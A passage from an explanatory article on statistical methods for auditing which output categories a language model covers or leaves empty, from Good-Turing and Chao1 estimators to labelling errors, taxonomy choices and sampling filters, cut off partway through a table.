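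The table gives an invented sample of 1,000 outputs that fall in 60 categories.

| Times the category occurred | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

Statisticians write f₁ for the number of categories that occurred once, f₂ for the number that occurred twice, and so on. Here f₁ = 20 and f₂ = 10.

**Good–Turing** is the method behind the estimate of sample coverage in the first section. One minus that coverage is the missing mass, the probability that the next output falls in a category not yet seen:

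missing mass ≈ f₁/n = 20/1,000 = 2%

We can see why this works by drawing one more output, for 1,001 in total. The last output is new if no other output shares its category. Because the outputs are independent, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the only one in its category. The chance that the last one is new therefore equals the expected share of the 1,001 outputs that are alone in their category. This equality is exact, and the only approximation comes from using the 1,000 outputs already collected instead of 1,001.

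Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, review what statisticians have proved about the estimate's error. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and its random error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. They also searched automatically for better estimators and found ones with a mean squared error about a fifth lower, so the simple ratio is hard to improve on by much. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the estimate on simulated data with 100 known categories. The estimate stayed close to the true missing mass both when the categories were equally common and when their frequencies were steeply unequal.

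The same reasoning extends to thresholds above one. By Lee and Böhme's general formula, the categories that occurred *k* times have a combined probability of about (k + 1) × fₖ₊₁/n. For categories with fewer than three outputs, including none, this adds up to (20 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 6)/1,000, or 5.8%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for machine-learning systems, because a system may be unreliable in situations it has rarely met as well as in those it has never met. The paper uses "blind spot" to mean only that data are scarce, whether or not there should have been more.

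**Chao1** estimates the number of missing categories, where Good–Turing estimates their combined probability. It takes its name from the statistician Anne Chao, and with S for the number of categories seen, it is:

total categories ≥ S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 60 + 400/20 = 80

The formula follows from the chance of seeing each category a given number of times. If a category's expected count in the sample is λ, it occurs zero, one or two times with probabilities of about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all categories gives the expected values of f₀ (the number unseen), f₁ and f₂. For these expected values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂), with equality only if the rare categories are all equally rare. If some are much rarer than others, the true number of unseen categories is higher than the formula gives.

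Chao1 is therefore a minimum. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which uses it to estimate how much of a musical repertoire a collection has missed, points out that the resulting coverage estimate is a maximum. In the example, the sample has found at most 60/80, or 75%, of what the model would eventually produce. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use the method to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has not yet found. They use a variant, S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which still works when no category occurred exactly twice. This variant gives 77 for the example.

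**Good–Toulmin** estimates how many new categories would turn up if the auditor collected more outputs. For *t* times as many outputs as the first sample, the estimate is an alternating sum:

new categories ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

For another 1,000 outputs, *t* is 1, and the first four terms give 20 − 10 + 6 − 4 = 12. Multiplying the missing mass by 1,000 would give 20, which is too high because the missing mass shrinks with each discovery.

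The sum becomes useless when *t* is much above 1. For another 3,000 outputs (*t* = 3), the first four terms are 60 − 90 + 162 − 324 = −192. Later terms can be much larger, since a single category that occurred ten times would contribute −59,049. The smoothed version multiplies each term by a weight that shrinks quickly for more common categories. The weight for f_s is the probability of at least *s* successes in *k* trials, each with success probability 1/(*t* + 1), where the auditor chooses *k*. With *k* = 4, the weights are 0.684, 0.262, 0.051 and 0.004, and the estimate becomes 41.0 − 23.6 + 8.2 − 1.3, or about 24 new categories.

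Smoothing makes the estimate more stable but less accurate on average. *UCS* (2026), which uses the method to choose worked examples for prompts, adds safeguards. It ignores categories whose counts exceed a maximum, optionally fits a smooth curve to the frequencies, and replaces any negative estimate with zero.

### When the list is known

A coverage auditor has an advantage over an ecologist because the taxonomy fixes *K*. If the 60 categories in the example belong to a list of 100, exactly 40 are empty. The auditor still has to estimate how many of those 40 the model would eventually produce, and the Chao1 estimate is at least 20. The rest may have zero probability or may just be far rarer, and a finite sample cannot distinguish the two.

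The estimates also don't identify which of the 40 empty categories belong to which group, but they do limit how common those categories can be in total. Good–Turing gives them a combined probability of about 2%, or 1 in 2,000 each on average, while the rule of three would allow each of them up to 0.3%.

Knowing *K* also lets the auditor check the estimators. If the list had only 70 categories, a Chao1 estimate of 80 would have to be too high, and the auditor would know that either the sample was unlucky or the outputs were not independent.

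An auditor who has a known list of categories and assumes a share for each can also calculate how many to expect to be empty by chance, by adding up (1 − p)ⁿ over the list. For example, if 100 of the categories each have a true share of 1 in 20,000, a sample of 10,000 outputs will miss about 61 of them by chance, so finding 61 empty categories would not be evidence of a problem with the model.

### Comparing models at equal sample sizes

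Coverage never falls as outputs are added, so a model with more outputs has an unfair advantage. Rarefaction corrects for this by estimating how many categories the larger sample would have covered at the smaller sample's size. The auditor could average the coverage of many random subsamples, but a formula gives the same answer. If a category has *x* of the *n* outputs, the chance that a random subsample of *m* outputs misses it is approximately (1 − m/n)ˣ. Subtracting this chance from 1 for each category and adding the results gives the expected number of categories covered.

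The ten-topic model covered nine topics with 1,000 answers. A random sample of 100 of those answers would include religion, which has one answer, 10% of the time and sport, which has 14, about 77% of the time. On average, such a sample would cover 7.8 topics. A second model that covered eight topics with 100 answers would therefore have done slightly better, although its raw coverage is lower.

The eight models in *GISTBench* need such a correction, since Fostiropoulos and colleagues counted between about 22,000 and 127,000 distinct phrases per model. GPT-OSS-120B had the most phrases and filled all 325 categories, while Qwen2-7B had the fewest and filled 318. Randomly cutting GPT-OSS-120B's phrases to Qwen2-7B's number would empty a category with one phrase 83% of the time and a category with ten phrases 15% of the time. If eight or nine of GPT-OSS-120B's categories had only one phrase,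 the cut would empty about seven of them on average, which is the whole difference between the two models.

Comparing models on the same number of phrases measures how varied each model's phrases are. Comparing them on the same number of users instead measures what those users would receive, so a model that names more interests per user rightly gets credit for it.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses a related baseline for conversations between language models. It uses the overall word frequencies in each conversation to calculate how many distinct words to expect after a given amount of text. After 500 rounds, the models had used 3,572 distinct words on average, against an expected 3,382. Without the expected figure, a reader could not tell whether 3,572 was high or low.

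### KnowSum and the disease lists

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (June 2025), Li, Xin and colleagues applied the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimate, which they call smoothed Good–Turing, to nine language models. Their method, KnowSum, estimates how many valid items a model could name, including those it has not named yet. In one experiment, they asked each model 3,000 times for 50 human diseases at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They matched the names to the 11,872 entries of the Human Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue, and merged synonyms. Then they counted how often each disease occurred and estimated how many more diseases would appear in 100 times as many requests.

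The table gives their results and the approximate number of valid answers per model, calculated by dividing the published count of a common disease by its published share of the answers.

| Model | Valid answers (approx.) | Diseases observed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B | 113,000 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| LLaMA 3 3B | 116,000 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 38,000 | 859 | 1,276 |
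| Qwen2.5 7B | 136,000 | 763 | 763 |
| GPT-4o | 145,000 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 134,000 | 523 | 706 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 149,000 | 298 | 306 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54,000 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 139,000 | 193 | 752 |

Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the results are now mainly useful as a test of the method. Observed coverage of the catalogue ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek-V3 to 15% for the larger LLaMA. The estimated totals would raise these figures to 6% and 64%. They also change the ranking, with DeepSeek-V3 rising from last place to sixth, Gemini 1.5 Flash falling from seventh to last, and GPT-4o overtaking Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues conclude that rankings based only on observed outputs can be misleading.

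Some comparisons hold despite the unequal numbers of valid answers. The larger LLaMA's answers covered the most diseases, even though six of the other eight models had more valid answers. Reducing those six to its sample size could not raise their counts, so it would still lead them. Mistral's answers likewise covered more diseases than Qwen2.5's, with under a third as many valid answers. However, the larger LLaMA had three times as many valid answers as Mistral, and rarefaction would be needed to show how much of its lead comes from the larger sample.

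Claude named more diseases than DeepSeek-V3, 213 against 193, in well under half as many valid answers, yet its estimated total is lower, at 686 against 752. This reversal is unreliable. Several diseases occurred exactly 1,086 times in Claude's answers, which suggests that Li and colleagues had about 1,086 usable lists from it instead of 3,000. The estimates project to 100 times the number of lists, so Claude's projection covers far fewer lists than DeepSeek-V3's. With equal numbers of lists, Claude might well have had the higher figure on both measures.

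A bigger problem is how far the estimates extrapolate. For seven of the nine models, including Claude and DeepSeek-V3, Li and colleagues set *k* to 8. With t = 100, the formula adds about 8 to the estimated total for each disease that occurred once, subtracts 26 for each that occurred twice, adds 52 for each that occurred three times and subtracts 65 for each that occurred four times. If one disease had occurred three times instead of twice, the estimate would have risen by 79. The totals for Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and Claude are all within 77 of one another, so one extra mention of one disease could reorder them.

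The same applies to a reversal that Li and colleagues highlight from a parallel experiment on mathematical theorems. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). If two theorems had occurred three times instead of twice, that would have more than covered the difference of 125. The larger LLaMA's lead in diseases, by contrast, is over 4,500 and would remain after many such changes.

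Li and colleagues tested their estimates by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new items it contained, over 100 random shuffles. The predictions were close to the truth, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the sample. They also report that the totals level off at around t = 80. This isn't evidence that the models had few diseases left to name, because the formula levels off whatever the data. As *t* grows with *k* fixed at 8, the amounts it adds and subtracts settle at 8, 28, 56, 70 and so on, and further extrapolation has no effect.

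Qwen2.5's estimate of no unseen diseases is also hard to believe. More likely, the sum came out negative and the calculation replaced it with zero. The observed counts, adjusted for sample size, are a sounder basis for ranking these models than most of the estimated totals.

### What breaks the estimators

All these methods assume that each output is an independent draw from the same distribution. If outputs come in groups of ten that always share a topic, 1,000 outputs contain only as much information as 100, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3% instead of 0.3%. This can happen when an auditor collects many outputs from one conversation, because earlier answers influence later ones. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem in their own work, where each search method produces its prompt fragments in one batch.

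Diseases within a single list are dependent in a different way. A model that has just named asthma will usually not name it again in the same list, so the 50 diseases in a list are not 50 independent draws. This barely affects the rule of three. A disease missing from all 3,000 lists would appear in fewer than about 0.1% of lists. At 50 diseases per list, that is about 0.002% of answers, the same limit as treating all 150,000 answers as independent.

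The estimates of unseen categories are affected more, because several rare diseases can appear together in one list. Suppose a model repeats nearly the same list thousands of times, then once writes a list of 50 diseases that occur nowhere else. With the KnowSum settings, that one list would add 50 to the observed total and about 380 to the estimate of unseen diseases. DeepSeek-V3's answers look vulnerable to this, because six diseases each occurred exactly 2,813 times, as they would if every usable list contained all six. A safer analysis would treat the list as the unit, resample whole lists and report how much the estimate changes.

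The missing mass in a coverage audit also depends on the auditor's mix of prompts. *Forking* (2026), which applies the Good–Turing identity to the ways a piece of training text can continue, notes that the identity holds for one fixed context, and that pooling contexts requires a model of how often each one occurs. If a category appears only in response to one kind of request, and the audit contains few such requests, the category will look rare or absent.

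The settings that control randomness also affect the results. Li and colleagues found more diseases and theorems, and estimated higher totals, at temperature 1 than at 0.7. Nucleus sampling, which sets the probability of the least likely tokens to zero, lowered both figures. The estimates therefore describe what a model would produce if given more requests with the same settings.

At temperature 0, the extreme case, the model always chooses its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt 30,000 times produces essentially the same output each time. No category occurs exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates the missing mass as zero. An auditor who accepted this estimate would conclude that the sample had covered every category, even though it effectively contained only one draw.

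Fostiropoulos and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, but the outputs still varied because each prompt contained a different part of some user's history. The independent units are the users, at most 1,000 per dataset. If a category is missing for all 1,000 users in a dataset, the rule of three implies only that it would appear in the model's outputs for fewer than about 0.3% of similar users, even if the model generated thousands of phrases. The phrase counts also can't be used as f₁ and f₂, because they exclude repeats.

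## How far do the labels and the list decide the result?

The calculations in the last section assume that the labeller, whether a person or a model, puts every output in the right category. At a threshold of one, a single mistake can make an empty category look covered. Let *e* be the chance that any one output lands in a given category by mistake. If a model never produces that category and the auditor labels *N* outputs, then:

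chance that errors fill the category = 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

In the audit by Fostiropoulos and colleagues, Qwen2-7B had the smallest set of distinct interest phrases, about 22,000. If *e* were 1 in 10,000, a category that Qwen2-7B never produced would contain an average of 2.2 phrases that belonged elsewhere, and would have an 89% chance of looking covered. For GPT-OSS-120B, with about 127,000 phrases, the average would be nearly 13, and the category would almost certainly look covered. These errors therefore favour models with more outputs, which already benefit from larger samples.

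An error rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to each category separately, so a labeller would reach it by misfiling 3.2% of phrases and scattering them evenly over the other 324 categories. That labeller would be right 97% of the time but could still hide almost nine in ten of Qwen2-7B's real gaps. Real errors are less evenly scattered, since a labeller is more likely to file a phrase about houseplants under Landscaping than under Opera. Gaps in categories that resemble a large category are therefore the most likely to be hidden.

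Labellers can also create false gaps by missing outputs that belong to a category. If a labeller recognises each such output with probability *s*, a category with *m* of them will look empty with probability (1 − *s*)ᵐ. With *s* at 50% and three outputs, that is 12.5%. If the labeller never uses the category, *s* is zero, and the category will look empty however many outputs belong to it. This is more likely when categories overlap. The list of 325 categories includes both Gaming Strategy and Game Overview & Strategy, and a labeller that always chose one would leave the other empty, even if the model had named hundreds of strategy games.

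### Remedies for labelling errors

An auditor can most easily catch labelling errors by reading every output in the categories that have only a few. If 30 categories hold fewer than ten outputs each, there are at most 270 to read. This exposes categories that contain only mislabelled outputs, but not false gaps, where a category looks empty because its outputs were put in other categories. To find those, the auditor can search the other categories for words connected with the missing topic. The auditor can also test the labeller in advance by writing a few outputs that clearly belong in each category and checking how it labels them.

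Raising the threshold also helps, but the right threshold depends on the number of outputs. With *e* at 1 in 10,000, a threshold of five would cut the chance of a falsely covered category from 89% to 7% for Qwen2-7B. For GPT-OSS-120B, the chance would still be over 99%, and getting it below 5% would take a threshold of about 20. A threshold that high would also discard categories that the model does produce, but only rarely.

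A third option is to have people label a random sample and use it to correct the model's counts. If *p* is the true share of outputs in a category, the labeller will report a share *q* that combines the members it recognises with the outsiders it lets in:

q = s × p + e × (1 − p), so p = (q − e) ÷ (s − e)

Suppose a labeller puts 50 of 10,000 outputs in a category, so *q* is 0.5%, and the human sample shows that *s* is 80% and *e* is 0.2%. The corrected share is 0.3% ÷ 79.8%, or 0.38%, which is about 38 outputs. If the labeller had put only 20 outputs there, the corrected share would be zero, and all 20 could be mistakes.

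This works well for common categories but badly for rare ones, which are the ones that matter in a coverage audit. By the rule of three, to show that *e* is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs by hand and find no errors. Reading every output in the small categories is much less work.

### How often do model labellers get it wrong?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels made by language models lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models did the tasks with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with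 the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for half. Conclusions drawn at random would be wrong 62.5% of the time on the same measure. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in errors, so careful prompting is unlikely to be enough to prevent them. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so ordinary material would probably have been harder to label.

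The study tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but the share of real effects that went undetected rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. A coverage audit involves a similar trade-off, because a correction strict enough to remove every category wrongly counted as covered will also remove some that are covered.

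The best models in that study were from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation, and current ones should make fewer mistakes. However, *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models also often categorised arguments wrongly. The researchers gave four models 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about the foods that shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models had to say whether each comment supported the rule and assign its main argument to one of 17 categories. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, the models were right about support or opposition at least 91% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right category for the argument only 70% of the time, GPT-5.4 63%, Llama 3.3 55% and Mistral Medium 41%.

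Some of these mismatches are reasonable alternative readings, because one comment can make several arguments. They can still distort a coverage audit that allows only one label per text. If every comment about food waste also mentions the burden on small shops, and the labeller always picks the burden, the waste category will be empty even if each choice is reasonable.

The models used 15 or 16 of the 17 categories on average. Experts drew up the list from a random sample of 303 of the same comments, so each category presumably fitted at least one comment. If so, the one or two categories a model left empty are false gaps.

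### Labelling in the interest audit

In the *GISTBench* audit, Llama-3.3-70B labelled the interest phrases three at a time, with the full list of categories provided each time. Fostiropoulos and colleagues checked its labels by hand, but they don't report how many they checked or how many were wrong. Their formal annotation study, in which four people each judged 2,000 items, tested two other steps of the benchmark, so there is no published error rate to put into the formula.

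The empty categories provide some indirect evidence about how often phrases are mislabeled. DeepSeek-R1 produced about 78,500 phrases and left five categories empty. If labeling errors had put 1 in 10,000 phrases into each of those five, each would have had about a 0.04% chance of staying empty, so the actual rate for those five must have been much lower. But they are by definition the categories that errors missed, so they provide little evidence about the error rate in categories that contain only one or two phrases.

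The finding of high coverage probably holds despite labeling errors. If Qwen2-7B's phrases follow the same pattern as those of all eight models together, the smallest 55% of its categories average about 12 phrases each, well above the 2.2 that errors would add at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The small differences between models are less certain, because a handful of mislabeled phrases could account for the seven-category gap between Qwen2-7B and GPT-OSS-120B.

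The labeller also had to put every phrase in exactly one category, with no general option for "none of these". The only catch-all categories are Other Sports and Other Fine Art. The list's only category for law is Law Enforcement, so an interest in contract law would have to go there, or perhaps under Politics & Government. Forced choices like this can fill a category with phrases that don't belong in it, and they also hide the fact that the list leaves out a whole subject.

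An "other" category avoids both problems, but a labeller may use it for anything difficult, which would empty the niche categories that the audit is meant to check. An auditor who includes one should report how many outputs fall into it and read a sample of them. If many share a subject, the list needs a category for it.

### Merging and splitting categories

Even with perfect labels, the auditor can change coverage by changing the list of topics. The ten-topic model from the first section wrote 1,000 answers and covered every topic except law. The table shows how its coverage changes when the auditor merges or splits topics without changing the answers.

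| Change to the list | Topics covered | Topics on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Merge law with religion | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Split law into criminal, family and contract law | 9 | 12 | 75% |
| Merge technology with science | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Split technology into three parts, all of them used | 11 | 12 | 92% |

Merging an empty category with a covered one raises coverage, and splitting an empty one lowers it. Merging two covered categories lowers coverage slightly, and splitting a covered one raises it slightly if every part has an output. But as a list becomes finer, more and more of the parts will be empty. A thousand answers can fill at most 1,000 categories, so they could cover at most 8.4% of the catalogue of 11,872 diseases used in KnowSum.

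A model's coverage score depends on how detailed the categories are, as the interest taxonomy shows. Its 325 categories belong to 35 broader domains, with about nine categories per domain on average. No model left more than eight categories empty, so every model would score 100% on domains unless its empty categories included every category in a small domain. Publishing coverage at both levels would let readers see how much the result depends on the level of detail.

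The level of detail also varies within the list. Six categories have names beginning with "Pet", including Pet Training and Pet Toys & Accessories, while Politics & Government is a single category. A model that never mentioned politics would lose 0.3 percentage points of coverage, and one that missed the six pet categories would lose 1.8. Coverage gives each category the same weight, so whoever writes the list can make omitting a subject count for more by splitting it into more categories.

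Concentration measures also depend on the list, some more than others. Najera and colleagues first let their models make up their own labels for the comments, which produced an average of 137 to 237 different arguments, depending on the model. When the models labeled the same comments using the 17 fixed categories, the entropy of the labels fell from 5.2–6.0 bits to 2.2–2.5 bits, so the effective number of categories dropped from 36–64 to about five. The Gini coefficient hardly changed, staying between 0.71 and 0.77, because it measures how unequal the categories are, not how many there are.

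The fixed list also concealed disagreement between the models about what the comments were arguing. With free labels, the four models gave three or four substantially different readings of 78% of the comments, compared with 12% under the fixed list. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed these differences without resolving them, and the low accuracy on its categories supports this.

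### When models write the list

Auditors increasingly have a model draw up the categories, and the choice of model affects the result. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) asked eight models to write codebooks, which are lists of categories with rules for applying them. They used 668 interviews, divided into 13,166 short passages, from six projects in one organisation, on subjects such as staff training and teamwork. For each project, every model wrote a codebook from the same 15 interviews and then applied it to all of the project's interviews.

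The codebooks ranged from an average of 15.0 categories for GPT-4.1 to 25.0 for DeepSeek v4-pro. For workload, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 separated overall sustainability, working hours, causes of workload, protected time, and stress. GPT-4.1 used only three categories: intensity, task allocation, and task switching. If nobody in a new set of interviews mentioned protected time, Opus's list would have an empty category and GPT-4.1's would not.

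Tamme and colleagues also report a figure that they call coverage, but theirs is the share of passages that received at least one category, while category coverage measures how much of the list appears in the passages. Their figure ranged from 61% to 75%, and longer lists did not reliably cover more passages. DeepSeek's 25 categories covered 66% of the passages, while the 22 written by Claude Sonnet 5 covered 75%.

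Besides measuring category coverage, every audit needs to check for outputs that fit none of the listed categories. If the outputs cover all ten categories on a list, coverage is 100% even if 40% of the outputs fit none of them. The auditor would have learned nothing about that 40%, which might include whole topics the list's author never thought of.

The figures of 61% to 75% only roughly measure how well the lists fit. They include passages the models put in a residual category for relevant material that fitted nowhere else, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. On the other hand, some uncoded passages were probably irrelevant, and others are uncoded only because the model skipped them in its reply. A better measure would be the share of relevant passages that received a specific category.

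Tamme and colleagues warn that counting categories gives higher scores to lists that split the material into fragments, while counting coded passages gives higher scores to broad categories that hold almost anything. They found that the effective number of categories mostly followed the length of the list. When all the models applied the lists Opus wrote, the effective number was 16.0 for the project with 19 categories and 22.6 for the two projects with 26 and 27 categories.

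The study also gives a reason not to trust a labeller just because it is consistent. When models used their own lists, they agreed with their own repeated labels at between 0.76 and 0.92 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Different models applying the same list agreed at only about 0.69. Running one labeller three times would therefore miss many of the disagreements that a second labeller would reveal. The study had no human coding for comparison, so it isn't known which model was most accurate.

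A more basic limitation is that a list written from the material it will be used on cannot show what that material leaves out. Tamme and colleagues told the models to include only categories that appeared in the sample, which is sensible for analysing interviews. To find what a model leaves out, an auditor would have to write the list from other material, such as people's answers to the same questions, and then apply it to the model's outputs.

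### Drawing a boundary around human answers

Researchers can also use human answers as the reference without sorting them into categories. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) used an embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared people and models on three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten words as different from one another as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

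For each task, they randomly split the human answers into equal reference and held-out sets. They measured the distance from each reference answer to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the reference set and used the median of these distances as the radius. A reference answer counted as covered if at least one model output was within that radius, and coverage is the share of reference answers covered. To show what a good score would be, they calculated the same figure for the held-out human answers, using as many as there were model outputs.

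The table gives averages for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. The ratio is the models' coverage divided by the held-out people's coverage. The last two columns show how the ratio changes when the researchers set the radius to the 25th percentile distance (narrow) or the 90th (wide) instead of the median.

| Task | Models | Held-out people | Ratio | Ratio, narrow radius | Ratio, wide radius |
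|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35.2% | 88.9% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Ten different words | 38.6% | 89.4% | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Fan fiction | 46.7% | 88.5% | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The models reached at most about half as many human answers as other people did. Their outputs were seldom strange, since on average at least 94% were within the radius of some human answer. At the lower temperature, 99.6% of the uses for a rope that Qwen2.5-7B gave were close to a human answer, but they reached only 9.5% of the human answers. The models did worst on unusual human answers, those far from most of the others.

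The radius works like the level of detail in a list. A wide radius groups loosely related answers together, as a broad category does, while a narrow one groups only close matches. The ratio for the rope task therefore ranges from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the radius, so no single figure should count as the models' true coverage. The direction of the result is much more secure. Yang and colleagues tried three embeddings and several other settings, and in every case the models reached fewer human answers on average than people did.

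Concentration also explains part of the result. With equal numbers of outputs, a model that often repeats the same ideas will reach fewer human answers, even if it would produce the others in a larger sample. When the researchers pooled all the outputs of the five models at both temperatures, ten times as many as they had from people, the ratio for the rope task rose from 0.40 to 0.84, which means the pool reached about 74% of the human answers. For fan fiction, the pool reached about 69%. Between them, the models could therefore produce many of the answers that a typical sample missed.

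When the method counts a human answer as covered, the model's answer may still not be clearly similar to it. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of neighbouring texts, with only moderate agreement. For the rope task, they found a clear similarity in 77% of covered pairs and 23% of uncovered ones. For fan fiction, only 32% of covered pairs had clearly similar events, compared with 11% of uncovered ones. A covered story may therefore share little more than a theme or setting with the model's version.

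The method doesn't identify what the missed answers have in common, so someone has to read them and look for a pattern. In the fan fiction, 89% of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B reached named a character from the books, compared with 60% of those it missed. The missed passages were about twice as likely to include characters from outside the series, and they had more sentence fragments. The fragments may be weak evidence about the model, because the human texts came from a fan-fiction website while the models wrote complete stories on request. Differences in how the two sets of texts were produced can look like blind spots, just as labelling errors can.

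### Taking the list from inside a model

Bohacek and colleagues use concepts that a model has already learned instead of writing a list. The sparse autoencoder described in the first section provides tens of thousands of these concepts, each with a short machine-written description. They run every question in a benchmark through the model and record how strongly it activates each concept, averaged over the words of the question. A concept's coverage is its total divided by the average total for all concepts, so a score of 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as much as the average one.

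The main results use the concepts of Llama 3.1 8B and ten common benchmarks. Together the benchmarks missed only about 1% of the concepts, but nine of the ten missed at least 30% individually. As with the pooled news texts, the combined figure hides these larger gaps. Most of the gaps are harmless. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to mention cooking times. Another model judged that 5% to 35% of the concepts were relevant, depending on the benchmark.

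Bohacek and colleagues then asked a model to pick out missing concepts that seemed to fall within a benchmark's purpose. Nothing in AGI Eval, a set of reasoning tests, activated a concept described as "the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". In a separate analysis, compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. The benchmark's project list confirms this. None of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool, so a model could be poor at working on both and still get a high score.

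The feature descriptions are not always reliable. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored badly on a concept described as adjusting the contrast of images, although the model handles only text. The researchers found that the passages activating this concept were photo-editing scripts, tutorials and information about edited images. A low score is also ambiguous, because the concept may just occur in the hardest questions. The coverage scores were stable when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the questions.

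A more serious limitation is that the method can detect only concepts the model represents in some form. A subject the model has never learned won't be on the list, so it can't show up as missing. Using another model's concepts may help. Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis of Llama with concepts from Gemma 2 2B and found similar broad themes. But Llama's list was 2.8 times as long, and the two lists divided the same subjects differently. For example, Llama had a concept for explaining how long something takes, while the closest match in Gemma covered dates and number sequences in general. The number of missing concepts therefore depends on which list the auditor uses, as it does with lists that people write.

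## Does an empty category show that the model cannot produce it?

An empty category does not show that the model cannot produce it. Even in a large, correctly labelled sample, a category can stay empty for three reasons. The model may lack the knowledge to produce it, even on request. The model may have the knowledge but rarely produce the category unless asked. Or the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, may block the tokens that would lead to it.

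The ten-topic model from the first section wrote nothing about law in 1,000 answers. An auditor could ask it a question about contract law, reword the original request ("Tell me something worth knowing"), or collect another sample with the filters switched off. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Ask for the category directly | Vary the prompt | Sample without filters, or read the probabilities |
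|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Wrong or empty answers | Stays empty, or fills with errors | Few or no sound answers |
| The model rarely offers it | Sound answers | Appears under some prompts | Very low probability, perhaps too low to find by sampling |
| The settings remove it | Sound answers | Appears where a prompt makes it likely enough to pass the filter | Appears often enough that the first sample should have contained it |

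A direct question should not give away the answer. If a model never names fencing as a sport, "Which sport uses a foil?" is a better test than "Is fencing a sport?" For a broad topic such as law, the auditor also has to check whether the answers are correct, because a labeller would file invented case law under law. A refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Varying the prompt can mean changing the wording, the input data or the required format. GPT-OSS-120B left most of the interest categories empty when it worked from music reviews but filled nearly all of them when it worked from richer histories, so it could produce them. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tests the format with 31 short prompts such as "Name a hobby.", changing only the clause that says how to reply. Models gave less varied answers in structured formats,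 which auditors often use because the answers are easy to count.

Another variation is to forbid the usual answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. The model could produce 37 all along, but it strongly favored 42.

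Reading the probabilities can reveal answers that no practical sample would contain. Jang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to choose between options in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. It chose A every time. For some of the proportions they tested, the most probable option was more than a million times as likely as the next. By the rule of three, an auditor would need over three million outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing an option that rare. Raising the temperature would not have corrected the imbalance, because restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17 and the software allowed at most 2.

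This test is simple when the answer is a single token. For a longer answer, the auditor can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but that gives the probability of only one wording. A category such as law includes many possible wordings, so the result is only a lower limit on the category's share.

### How sampling filters create exact zeros

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, though often a tiny one. Three common filters then discard the less likely tokens:

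- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction *m* of the most probable token's.

The software sets the other probabilities to exactly zero and scales up the remaining ones so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model has five possible answers to "Name a sport", each a single token.

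| Answer | No filter | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 | Min-p, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
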